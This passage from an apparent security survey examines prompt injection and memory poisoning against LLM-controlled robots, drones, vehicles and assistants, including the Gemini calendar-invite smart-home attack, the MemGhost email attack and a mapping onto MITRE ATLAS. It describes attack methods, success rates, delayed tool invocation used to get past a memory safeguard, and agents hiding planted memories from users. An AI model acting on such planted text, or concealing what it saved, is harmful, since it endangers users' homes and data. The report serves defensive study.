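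This trial measured the plan and execution stages on hardware, and the difference between eight collisions and none is too large to be due to chance. It assumed the write stage, since the poisoned examples were already in the prompt, and it did not include a later session. The survey of attack surfaces counts this study as one of its two records for context, memory and retrieval.

The attacker's function contained the dangerous behaviour, and the planted examples only led the model to call it, so the crash also did not result from a false belief about the road. Five Python developers reviewed 20 backdoored programs from an image-question task. They found nothing suspicious when the function's contents were hidden, and detected 65% of the programs when they could read all the code. An attacker who planted a false sentence in a memory file would not need such a function, but the sentence would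 have to lead the model itself to choose the dangerous action.

Clean examples gave little protection. On one of the image-question tasks, adding eight of them lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to 80.6%, a much smaller drop than the one correct records caused in the re-test of MINJA.

### A mobile robot attacked through its instructions

*A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o as the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. The robot had to find a red can in a room with walls, footballs and another moving robot. At each step, the model received a camera image, a map from a distance sensor, a human instruction and the result of its last command.

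The team's threat model includes sensor tampering, but the tested attacks all came through the human instruction. Some instructions were plainly dangerous, such as driving into a wall, while others sounded reasonable but worked against the task. Robot jailbreaks, in which a user tries to persuade a robot to do something its model should refuse, also come through human instructions, so neither kind of test shows how a robot treats its own saved records.

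Zhang and colleagues scored each trial from 0 to 1, giving full marks for reaching the can and fewer for running out of time or having an accident. Without a defence, the average score fell from 0.5 to 0.13 as the share of plainly dangerous instructions rose. As a defence, the researchers told the model that instructions might come from an attacker and asked it to assess each input. Scores were generally higher with this defence, reaching a maximum of 0.67.

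The model detected none of the reasonable-sounding attacks without the defence and between 13% and 54% of them with it, depending on how often they occurred. Polite instructions that undermined the task were harder to recognise than orders to crash.

The study's headline improvement of 30.8% averages relative gains in attack detection and navigation, after subtracting increases in response time and in the amount of text processed. The navigation score alone improved by 99.9%. The survey by Huang and colleagues reports a 30.8% rise in task success for a framework of the same design. This is probably the same composite figure, mislabeled as a rise in task success.

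The trial tested whether the model accepted the attacker's text and whether the simulated robot then acted on it. It measured the robot's actions poorly because the score combines accidents with delays. The record of the last command is a very short memory, but nobody attacked it. The robot's software also compared each planned movement with the measured distance to obstacles and asked the model for a new command if the movement looked unsafe. Such a check can prevent some collisions even when the model has accepted the attacker's text.

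### Signs read by drones and vehicles

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading text in a robot's surroundings. They tested the attack on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open-weight model, which both read images as well as text. The attacker adjusted a sign's wording and appearance until it reliably changed the model's decision.

The strongest result on motion comes from a drone in AirSim, a flight simulator. The drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign labeled that roof safe. The simulation was a closed loop, so the drone's movements changed what its camera captured next. The sign stayed in view throughout, and the test did not involve memory.

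The team also used a small physical vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The figures measure how often the model told the vehicle to proceed, not how often the vehicle collided. The paper defines a successful attack as one that makes the vehicle move forward and collide, but its evaluation only records the commands the model gave for photographs taken with the vehicle's camera. The signs, lighting and camera were real, so the result is stronger than one from edited images, but it covers only uptake and planning.

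GPT-4o's explanations resemble the reasoning in the simulated kitchen. In one case, the model identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but gave more weight to the sign's false statement and concluded that moving forward was safe. A robot that rechecks its surroundings before acting on a saved note could make the same mistake, because the model may still give more weight to the note than to an obstacle it detects.

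### Printed notes and newer models

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) tested GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model received a photograph of a real table with plastic fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note, and had to choose an object and a basket. The robot arm did not move, and a plan to put fruit in the wrong basket is not physically unsafe.

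Over 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the team separated noticing the note from following it.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the note | Follows it, once mentioned | Overall attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The first two columns multiply to give the third. Gemini noticed the note more often than GPT-4o but followed it less often when it did, so their overall rates are nearly equal. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's reasoning mentioned the note, which gives some support to monitoring reasoning. But many models' answers mentioned a note only to reject it, so a mention alone would not reliably indicate a successful attack.

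Success depended heavily on what the false text said. Notes that only labelled a place as a collection point or a default basket never succeeded. A false notice that the correct basket was out of use succeeded in 89% of trials with GPT-4o, 82% with Gemini and 3% with Qwen. The notice made the user's request seem impossible to carry out, whereas a label gave the model no reason to depart from it. If saved memories work similarly, a false record about a blocked route or a broken tool would be more dangerous than an irrelevant false detail.

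Clearer instructions did not always help either. Gemini followed the hostile notes in 21.3% of trials when the user named the basket and in 41.2% when the user spelled out the sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest the rate was higher when the user stated a rule because a hostile note could overwrite the rule.

None of these three models is at the frontier in late 2026. Newer models were still vulnerable in the tests of software agents and of driving planners with poisoned stores, but those tests did not measure a robot's motion.

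### How the stages fit together

The table compares the five trials by what moved and which stages the researchers measured.

| Trial | Platform | Hardware motion measured | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Simulated kitchen robots | No | Write to simulated execution, within one run and without a memory search |
| Liu and colleagues, contextual backdoors | Small robots and a full-size chassis | Yes | Plan and execution |
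| Zhang and colleagues, mobile robot | Simulated wheeled robot | No | Uptake and simulated execution |
| Burbano and colleagues | Simulated drone and small physical vehicle | No, commands scored from photographs | Uptake and plan, with simulated execution for the drone |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a robot's workspace | No | Uptake and plan |

Multiplying the rate at which an agent saves and recalls a false statement by the full-size vehicle's 80% collision rate would not give a valid estimate of the risk from poisoned memory, because those collisions depended on the attacker's function and on an object in front of the camera.

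The simulated kitchen is a closer match because the false claim passed through memory and the model's own reasoning. But Bob read the claim within 30 steps after it was written. A household robot might have to find the same claim weeks later among hundreds of other notes.

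## Demonstrations on deployed products and attempts seen in use

Some products already combine long-term memory with control of physical devices, which the robot trials mostly tested separately. Google's Gemini assistant can save facts about its user between conversations and operate lights, boilers and windows through Google Home, the company's service for connected devices. Security researchers have attacked both functions, using their own accounts. Other people have also tried to plant text in assistants' memories, but much less is known about whether they succeeded than about what they tried.

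### Devices in a flat in Tel Aviv

The main public case of planted text affecting physical devices is a set of attacks on Gemini. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. In three of them, a calendar invitation led Gemini to operate devices in a home.

The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with hostile instructions in its title. When the victim later asked Gemini about upcoming events, the Calendar agent fetched them for the orchestrator, the language model that plans the work. Google had allowed only the orchestrator to start other agents and had kept each agent's context private, but the orchestrator still read the Calendar agent's output, including the planted title. Later in the same conversation, after an ordinary reply from the victim, the orchestrator called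 the Google Home agent, which operated a device in the home.

Nassi and colleagues list three physical effects: opening the windows, switching on the boiler and switching the lights. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that, in a flat in Tel Aviv, the lights went out, the boiler came on, and motorised shutters rolled up over four windows in the living room and kitchen. If only the shutters moved and the windows stayed shut, a burglar would have gained less than the paper suggests, though anyone outside could have looked in. The paper's other scenarios affected data, conversations or the victim's phone, for example by starting a video call or deleting a calendar entry.

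The researchers told Wired they believed this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences. Liu and colleagues ran their vehicle trial earlier, in 2024, but they used software they had set up themselves, while Gemini was a product on general release.

This case included all five stages from planted text to physical effect. The invitation put the text in the calendar, the victim's question retrieved it, the model accepted it and planned a device command, and the device carried it out. However, the planted text was an instruction, so the case shows little about false premises such as the note about the empty study. The paper links to videos of the attacks working but gives no success rates.

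In the three device attacks, the instruction came from the calendar and stayed in the context of one session, so saved memory played no part. Only one of the 14 scenarios, the spread of false information, depended on Gemini's long-term memory, and Nassi and colleagues cited an earlier demonstration by another researcher for it. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later reported that the team had been unable to make Gemini save anything to long-term memory.

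### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The device attacks needed an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no particular moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine action by the victim (2):

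$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. A grid combines impact with likelihood.

| Effect | Safety impact | Overall impact | Risk | Estimated risk with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Severe | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low |
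| Switching the lights | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low |

The team rated the windows critical for privacy because someone could photograph the resident. It reserved a critical safety rating for life-threatening outcomes, such as an attacker taking over a moving car. According to the abstract, 73% of all the scenarios have a high or worse risk, but the list in the paper shows ten of 14, or 71%.

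"Very likely" in this method means the attack is easy to attempt. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini would follow the planted text or how many people would want to switch on someone else's boiler.

The last column is also a judgement. Nassi and colleagues estimated how much harder an attack would be with five added countermeasures, such as isolating agents from one another and asking the user to confirm actions, but they did not attack a system that had them. The new likelihood score was 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would have put the window attack back at high risk.

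### Google's changes and a second round of attacks

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it made Gemini ask users to confirm more kinds of sensitive action, including device control. It also says it improved its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers, programs that look for hostile instructions in the material Gemini reads. Google says it checked the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, but it gives no figures.

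Andy Wen, a security product director at Google, disputed part of the set-up, telling Wired that Nassi and colleagues had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks had arrived in an email subject or a document title instead. But according to the paper, all three device attacks used invitations, so the objection applies to all the physical cases. The researchers accept that the setting matters, but argue that most people keep the default and that a former friend or a colleague could get past a setting that admits only known senders.

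After Google's fixes, the original method failed in every attempt, but SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that text in phone notifications could again lead Gemini to operate home devices. In a separate demonstration, such text led Gemini to save a false name for the user in long-term memory. SafeBreach reported the new attacks to Google in August 2025, less than two months after Google gave its statement on the first set. In November, Google confirmed that an improved classifier had stopped them. SafeBreach sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such flaws, but Google acknowledged both sets.

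In the second round, SafeBreach poisoned memory and targeted physical devices in the same product, but in separate attacks. The false name did not affect any device. SafeBreach also made Gemini schedule a task to read out the user's recent messages every evening. A recurring task can keep acting after the conversation ends, even if the assistant never searches its memory, but this one did not operate a device either.

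### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had attacked the memories of both major assistants before the smart-home demonstration. In 2024 he tested ChatGPT's new memory feature, which was on by default. His post *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes three ways to plant memories. When ChatGPT read a shared document, it saved every item listed in it as a separate memory and used those memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image could also lead it to save false memories. Web pages were less reliable, because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from them, and Rehberger's workarounds succeeded only some of the time.

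He could plant dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. ChatGPT displayed a notice whenever it changed its memory, so an attentive user could spot the problem. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger then showed, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, that a false memory in the ChatGPT app for Mac computers could make the assistant send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024 that closed the route by which the data left. The fix did not address the write stage, so a website or document could still plant a memory.

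That was a sensible repair for a data leak, because the attacker can't steal data without the outside server. The same approach would do less for an assistant that controls many devices, because a developer who blocked one dangerous command would still have to consider every other command that the same false memory could influence.

In early 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* described a document that led Gemini to save false details about the user, including an age of 102. Gemini normally avoided using its memory tool while handling untrusted material, so the attack delayed the save until the user had replied. When Rehberger then asked about his age, Gemini gave the false one. As in ChatGPT, a notice appeared when the memory changed.

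Google rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact. Nassi and colleagues also rated false information planted in Gemini's memory as low risk, the lowest on their list, because they expected its effects to be mainly psychological. That seems fair for a chatbot that gets someone's age wrong, but it doesn't follow for an agent that controls household machines.

### An email that changes an agent's memory

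Rehberger's posts give no success rates for the full path from an outside message to changed behaviour in a later session. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured them for personal agents that read email. In their attack, MemGhost, the attacker sends one email and receives no feedback from the agent.

The team tested it on 56 cases. In each one, the agent found the hostile email among ordinary messages in a working test mailbox. Later, in a new session without the email, the agent received a request related to the false memory. An attack counted as fully successful only if the agent saved the memory, did not reveal this in its visible reply, and later behaved differently because of it.

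The agent either checked the inbox on a schedule with no user present (the background condition) or read the mail when the user asked for a summary (the foreground condition). The Claude models ran in an agent that the team built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit, and the other models ran in OpenClaw.

| Model | Saved, background | Changed later behaviour, background | Full success, background | Full success, foreground |
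|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

The abstract reports 87.5% (49 of 56 cases) for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% (40 of 56) for the Claude Code agent with Sonnet 4.6. Both figures are for background runs. With a user present, the counts were 42 and 27.

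The requirement that the attack stay hidden explains some of the lower figures. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases, but its long replies usually revealed what it had done. In another test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. Full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The false entry could keep influencing the agent unless the user read the report and deleted it.

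The way the team chose its cases raises the rates. It started with 200 candidate memories, placed each one directly into OpenClaw's memory, and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour as intended. The 56 test cases came from those 108. The other 92 were false memories that had no such effect even when they were certain to be in the store. If the attack had failed on all of those and succeeded at the same rate on the rest, the background figure for GPT-5.4 would be about 47%:

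$$\frac{108}{200} \times 0.875 \approx 0.47$$

This is only a rough correction, but it is closer to the chance that an attacker's first idea for a false memory would work.

The selection may also help explain why Dash and colleagues measured much lower rates on OpenClaw. They used a different model and a broad set of attacks, while Zhang and colleagues used a specialised attack. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. One of them reached 78.6% against Grok 4.1 Fast in the background condition, so some cheaper models were vulnerable to methods that the stronger ones resisted.

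The specialised attack also worked on other agent programs. With GPT-5.4 in the background condition, it succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. When the team replaced OpenClaw's files with Mem0, it succeeded in 85.7%.

The agents were real software, but the team ran them in isolated containers with invented users. The tests began with the hostile email already in the inbox, so they did not cover spam filtering. They also did not measure whether a false memory would survive weeks of use. One of the five risk categories was health and safety, but no agent controlled a physical device. The team did not test PHILIA, the robot system that uses OpenClaw's memory.

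### Companies that want assistants to remember them

In February 2026, Microsoft published evidence of attempts outside research to poison AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its security staff examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts to influence what the assistants remembered. The attempts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one of the businesses sold security products.

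The attempts used links or buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Free software for making such buttons was already available, and its promoters described it as a way to make a website more visible in AI answers.

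Unlike the email attack, this method delivers the text through the user's channel, as if the user had typed it, so an assistant that distrusts outside documents might still accept it. Microsoft classifies the cases as memory poisoning under MITRE ATLAS.

Microsoft's figure of 50 is the number of different attempts, not the number of affected users. Suppose one of the links reached 10,000 people, 200 clicked it, the assistant saved the request for 100 of them, and ten of those later asked a question that the saved request could affect. Microsoft would count this as one attempt, and would do the same if nobody had clicked.

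Microsoft did not report how many clicks led to a saved memory or a changed answer. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The count of 50 attempts is probably too low, because the search covered email traffic and many such buttons are on ordinary web pages. The financial losses and risks to children that Microsoft describes are hypothetical examples of harm from biased advice.

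A second source of attempts is OpenClaw's public collection of skills, which are add-on packages that tell the agent how to do particular tasks. *ClawdPwned*, a security audit of 2,556 skills, judged 49 (about 2%) likely to be malicious. At least one put attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory. Such an audit can show what a skill is built to do, but finding out whom it affected requires installation records and users' memory files.

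Both findings give some idea of the attackers' motives. The companies in Microsoft's findings wanted favourable recommendations, while many of the malicious skills were designed to obtain payment details, passwords or other private data. None of the reported attempts aimed to move or damage anything physical. That may change as more assistants control devices, but the people now trying to poison memories have commercial aims that tampering with a stranger's devices would not advance.

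### Physical harm in incident records

Incident databases list some of these cases, but an entry does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, classifies the smart-home demonstration as an incident because the researchers actually took control of the devices. An AI system generated that classification, and the devices were part of the researchers' own test. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) covers Rehberger's demonstration, in which he planted all the false memories himself. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, has a copy of the Wired report.

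None of these entries describes an injury or property damage caused by a poisoned memory. However, they don't come from a systematic search of the databases or of news from late 2026, so such harm may have occurred. Wen told Wired in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws in the Gemini study, and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". His first statement covers only those flaws, and he made the second before Microsoft published its count.

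Physical harm of this kind could also be hard to recognise. If a heater comes on unexpectedly, its owner will probably suspect a fault or a forgotten timer. To trace the event to a false memory, an investigator would need a record of what the agent retrieved before it sent the command and where that memory came from. The owner may also have had no warning. In the email study, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 gave the user no visible sign of the attack in any of its 56 background runs.

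## What the MITRE ATLAS catalogue covers, and where it stops short of robot motion

Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant memories in AI assistants, and classified the attempts under an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. Shared names help security staff find similar cases and relevant defences. ATLAS lists several techniques for planting text in an agent's memory, conversation or retrieval store, but none for the step in which an agent's command moves a machine.

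### What the catalogue contains

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for version 2026.07, organises attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as persistence (keeping access to a system across restarts and other interruptions). A technique is a way to pursue an aim, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. The file also lists defences, called mitigations, and case studies of particular attacks.

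Version 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), so the combined total rose from 112 to 178 in ten months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a project with 16 companies for more than 45 of the recent additions. It also reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so newer versions have probably appeared by December, and some labels may have changed.

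An entry's date is the day MITRE added it, which can be long after the attack became known. Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT in 2024, but MITRE didn't add the entry for poisoned memory until September 2025.

Each case study lists the target and, where known, the attacker, and classes the event as an exercise or an incident. Of the first 30, seven are incidents and 23 are exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to test it or to make a point. The targets include malware detectors, face recognition, translation services, chatbots and email assistants, but no robots, vehicles or household devices. MITRE has since added more case studies, and these are more likely to include such a device because its recent work focuses on agents. A case study's summary could describe a physical effect even though no technique names one.

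### What the maturity labels measure

Since September 2025, every technique has carried a maturity label for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE defines three levels:

| Label | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | The technique has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
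| Realized | A threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident |

One case is enough for any of these labels, so a technique that worked once in a hundred attempts could get the same label as one that worked every time. "Realized" also doesn't mean that a technique is common or caused serious harm.

The labels can also understate the evidence. In April 2026, MITRE added an entry for deepfake phishing and labelled it Feasible, but the entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a reported fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. By MITRE's definition, the label should be Realized.

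This matters to people who use the labels to decide what to work on. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts emerging threats from mature ones. Using it to hide the Feasible techniques would remove only 18 of the 178, but those 18 include deepfake phishing and the entry for poisoned data that an agent reads through its tools.

Labels on two separate techniques also don't show that the techniques work in combination. Suppose one team plants a false note in an office assistant's memory, and another makes a warehouse robot drop a box by giving it a hostile order. Both techniques would count as Demonstrated, but nobody would have shown that a false note can make a robot drop a box. The results come from different systems, and a defence in either one might have stopped the other team's attack.

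### The entries for planted text

ATLAS lists the attacks in this field under several entries. The table uses the catalogue's codes without the "AML" prefix.

| Entry | Added | Maturity | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | May 2021 | Realized | Manipulates the data, labels or feedback from which a model learns |
| LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) | October 2023 | Realized | Gives a model input that makes it act in unintended ways |
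| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | October 2023 | Demonstrated | Places that input in another source, such as a website or database |
| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | March 2025 | Demonstrated | Puts harmful content in data that a RAG system indexes |
| False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) | March 2025 | Demonstrated | Hides a false document inside an ordinary entry |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) | September 2025 | Demonstrated | Manipulates an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently |
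| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | September 2025 | Demonstrated | Changes what the model remembers in later chat sessions |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (T0080.001) | September 2025 | Demonstrated | Adds instructions that affect the rest of a conversation |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | November 2025 | Feasible | Manipulates a data source that an agent reads through a tool |

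In ATLAS, context poisoning covers only memory and conversation threads. ATLAS lists attacks on retrieval stores separately, although retrieved text also enters the model's context. Someone who searched only for context poisoning would therefore miss the techniques closest to PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison.

According to the entry for training data, bad behaviour can persist in a model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. A closely related entry, Poison AI Model, covers changes to the weights, including by fine-tuning. It better fits the driving and household backdoors that Jiao and colleagues tested, because their attacker fine-tuned the model and the retrieved record only triggered the behaviour. ATLAS also has an entry for inserting such a trigger, but it applies only to predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and not to the LLM planners that Jiao's and Chen's teams attacked.

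RAG Poisoning explicitly includes false or misleading information as well as instructions. In a special case, False RAG Entry Injection, the attacker writes part of a document so that the model mistakes it for a separate search result, possibly with an invented title, author and date. Monitoring tools may detect only the ordinary document around it, and nobody can delete the false entry directly because the store has no separate record of it. A robot that judged its notes by their recorded source and date could be misled in the same way if its model read those details from the text.

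In one case study, from August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity emailed a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that adds incoming mail to its retrieval store. The email contained both false bank details for a supplier and instructions that made Copilot cite the email as its source. A user who asked for the supplier's details would get the attacker's account, with a citation that made the answer look reliable. The user would still have to make the transfer, whereas a household robot that read a false record could act on it directly.

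The Memory entry is described more narrowly than the RAG entry. MITRE says planted memories may contain malicious instructions or promote the attacker's hidden agenda, for example by manipulating the user. The parent entry refers to adding "instructions or preferences". Neither description mentions facts. A false fact about a room, like the note about the empty study, still fits the general definition because it changes the agent's later behaviour, so an analyst could reasonably file it there. But a programmer who built a filter from the description might look only for commands.

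The label on the Memory entry is open to dispute. The attempts that Microsoft counted and the malicious OpenClaw skills both appeared outside a laboratory, which supports "Realized". But neither source showed that a victim's assistant had changed its behaviour, and MITRE may not count a firm that wants an assistant to recommend it as a threat actor. "Demonstrated" is the safer label until someone publishes a case in which an attack changed how a victim's assistant behaved.

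The Thread entry applies to conversations with several participants, where one person's message can change how the agent treats the others. MITRE's example is an agent in a shared workplace chat. The simulated kitchen robots are similar, since a false claim from one robot's observations reached another through their shared memory. That memory lasted for only one run, so Thread describes the case better than Memory.

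### One source, several labels

AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning is the only entry in the table labelled Feasible, although it describes an ordinary situation. An agent's tool works correctly, but an attacker has changed the contents of the database, knowledge base or search index it reads from. For a robot, the altered source might be a building plan or an online appliance manual.

MITRE separates this from several related cases. If the tool itself is hostile and changes its replies, the entry is AI Agent Tool Poisoning. If the agent reads a website that the attacker owns, it is Drive-by Compromise. Text that arrives through an application open to outsiders, such as email, may also count as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application.

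These distinctions help a defender decide what to repair, but they make the maturity labels depend on how an analyst classifies a case. For example, a maintenance robot might look up a machine in an indexed collection of manuals, one of which contains a false pressure limit. If the analyst treats the collection as a retrieval store, the technique is RAG Poisoning, which is labelled Demonstrated. Treating the search as a tool would make the same case AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which is labelled Feasible.

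### Physical objects on the input side

ATLAS covers physical surroundings as a source of data. Physical Environment Access (T0041), dated 2021 and labelled Demonstrated, applies when an attacker influences a model by changing what its sensors take in. Another entry covers physical objects made to confuse models or sensors, such as printed patterns, disguises and laser pointers.

These entries, together with indirect prompt injection, cover the robot trials that used planted signs and printed notes. If a robot saved what it had read, the Memory entry would also apply.

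Some early case studies also involve cameras. Two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition by hijacking the camera input, and collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. A man in the United States wore wigs in photographs to pass identity checks and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments. Only the second attack used physical objects, and both led to stolen money, not physical motion.

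ATLAS has no matching technique for the output side. Its Execution tactic covers running malicious code on a computer, whereas in robotics "execution" usually means a machine carrying out its plan. Its Impact tactic covers damage to AI systems, data and business processes.

AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) is the ATLAS technique that comes closest to covering robot motion. MITRE added it in 2023, under the name LLM Plugin Compromise, and labels it Demonstrated. It covers attackers who use an agent to call its tools, for example to read private data, call connected services or run code. In July 2026 MITRE extended the description to agents that open other applications indirectly, for instance through a special link. A command to a boiler or a robot arm is also a tool call, so the technique applies up to the moment the agent sends it, but it doesn't cover whether the device then carries it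 out.

The consequences go under External Harms (T0048), which has five sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | What it covers | Would it cover a physical accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay | Not as written, since the property has to be lost in one of these ways |
| Reputational Harm | Loss of public trust in an organisation | Only the later effect on the maker's name |
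| Societal Harm | Harm to the public or to vulnerable groups | Possibly, if many people were affected |
| User Harm | Various harms to individual victims, including financial and reputational ones | Yes, as an unnamed kind of harm |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Theft of models, data or the use of a service | No |

ATLAS has no separate entry for bodily injury. User Harm is broad enough to include it, because the definition gives financial and reputational harm only as examples, but a search for User Harm would not separate physical injuries from reputational damage. A bystander hit by a delivery robot would be even harder to classify, since the bystander is not a user.

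The platform labels don't separate robots from other AI systems either. MITRE marks techniques as relevant to predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or enterprise systems, and many carry more than one label. A robot with an LLM planner and an assistant that books meetings are both agentic AI, so a robot maker who filtered the catalogue by platform would get the threats to both.

### The Gemini attack, step by step

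The attack on Gemini's smart-home functions reached real devices, so it is a good test of the catalogue. The table shows one way to match the attack's steps to ATLAS entries. MITRE's analysts might choose different entries for some steps, since several overlap.

| What happened | Stage | Closest ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker prepared hostile instructions | Before the write | LLM Prompt Crafting | Realized |
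| A calendar invitation brought them into the victim's account | Write | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated |
| The victim asked about events, and the orchestrator read the title | Retrieval | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
| The text stayed in the conversation and affected a later turn | Uptake | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | Demonstrated |
| The orchestrator acted only after the victim's next reply | Uptake | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Demonstrated |
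| The orchestrator called the Google Home agent | Plan | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated |
| The boiler, lights or shutters responded | Execution | None | – |
| A resident could have been photographed, robbed or hurt | After execution | External Harms: User Harm | Realized |

ATLAS closely matches the first six rows. It includes an entry for the pause before the device command, which MITRE describes as a way around controls that block tools while untrusted text is in the context.

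The seventh row set this attack apart from earlier attacks on assistants. Without an entry for it, a record that used only ATLAS labels would end with a tool call and look much like the record of an assistant tricked into sending an email. It would not show whether the boiler came on, how long it ran or whether anyone could switch it off.

The last row could mislead in the other direction, by making the evidence of injury seem much stronger than it is. "Realized" there means that attackers have harmed users of AI systems in some way, possibly financially. It does not refer to the Gemini demonstration, in which nobody was hurt.

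The maturity of a chain needs its own evidence, because the labels in the table would be the same if the researchers had tested the calendar on one product and the boiler on another. In fact, they ran the whole sequence on a real product, so the chain as a whole meets MITRE's standard for Demonstrated.

### When the attacker never calls the tool

A false premise is harder to fit into the catalogue. For example, an attacker could send an email that, when the household robot's agent reads it, plants the false note that the study is empty. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application covers how the text arrives, if "malicious prompts" can include a plain statement. The Memory entry covers the saved note.

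The mapping becomes doubtful a step earlier than it did for Gemini. MITRE defines AI Agent Tool Invocation as attackers using their access to an agent to invoke its tools. Here the user asked the robot to polish the empty rooms, and the agent called the polisher to carry out that request. The attacker influenced where the polisher went but did not ask for it to run. An analyst could read the entry broadly enough to cover this, but a strict reading would leave nothing to record between the false memory and the harm.

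The same difficulty arises with the car whose memory held a false record of a speed limit caused by a minor fault. The agents chose low target speeds through their normal planning, without calling any tool the attacker had named. The poisoned memory is easy to record in ATLAS terms, but the slow driving it caused is not.

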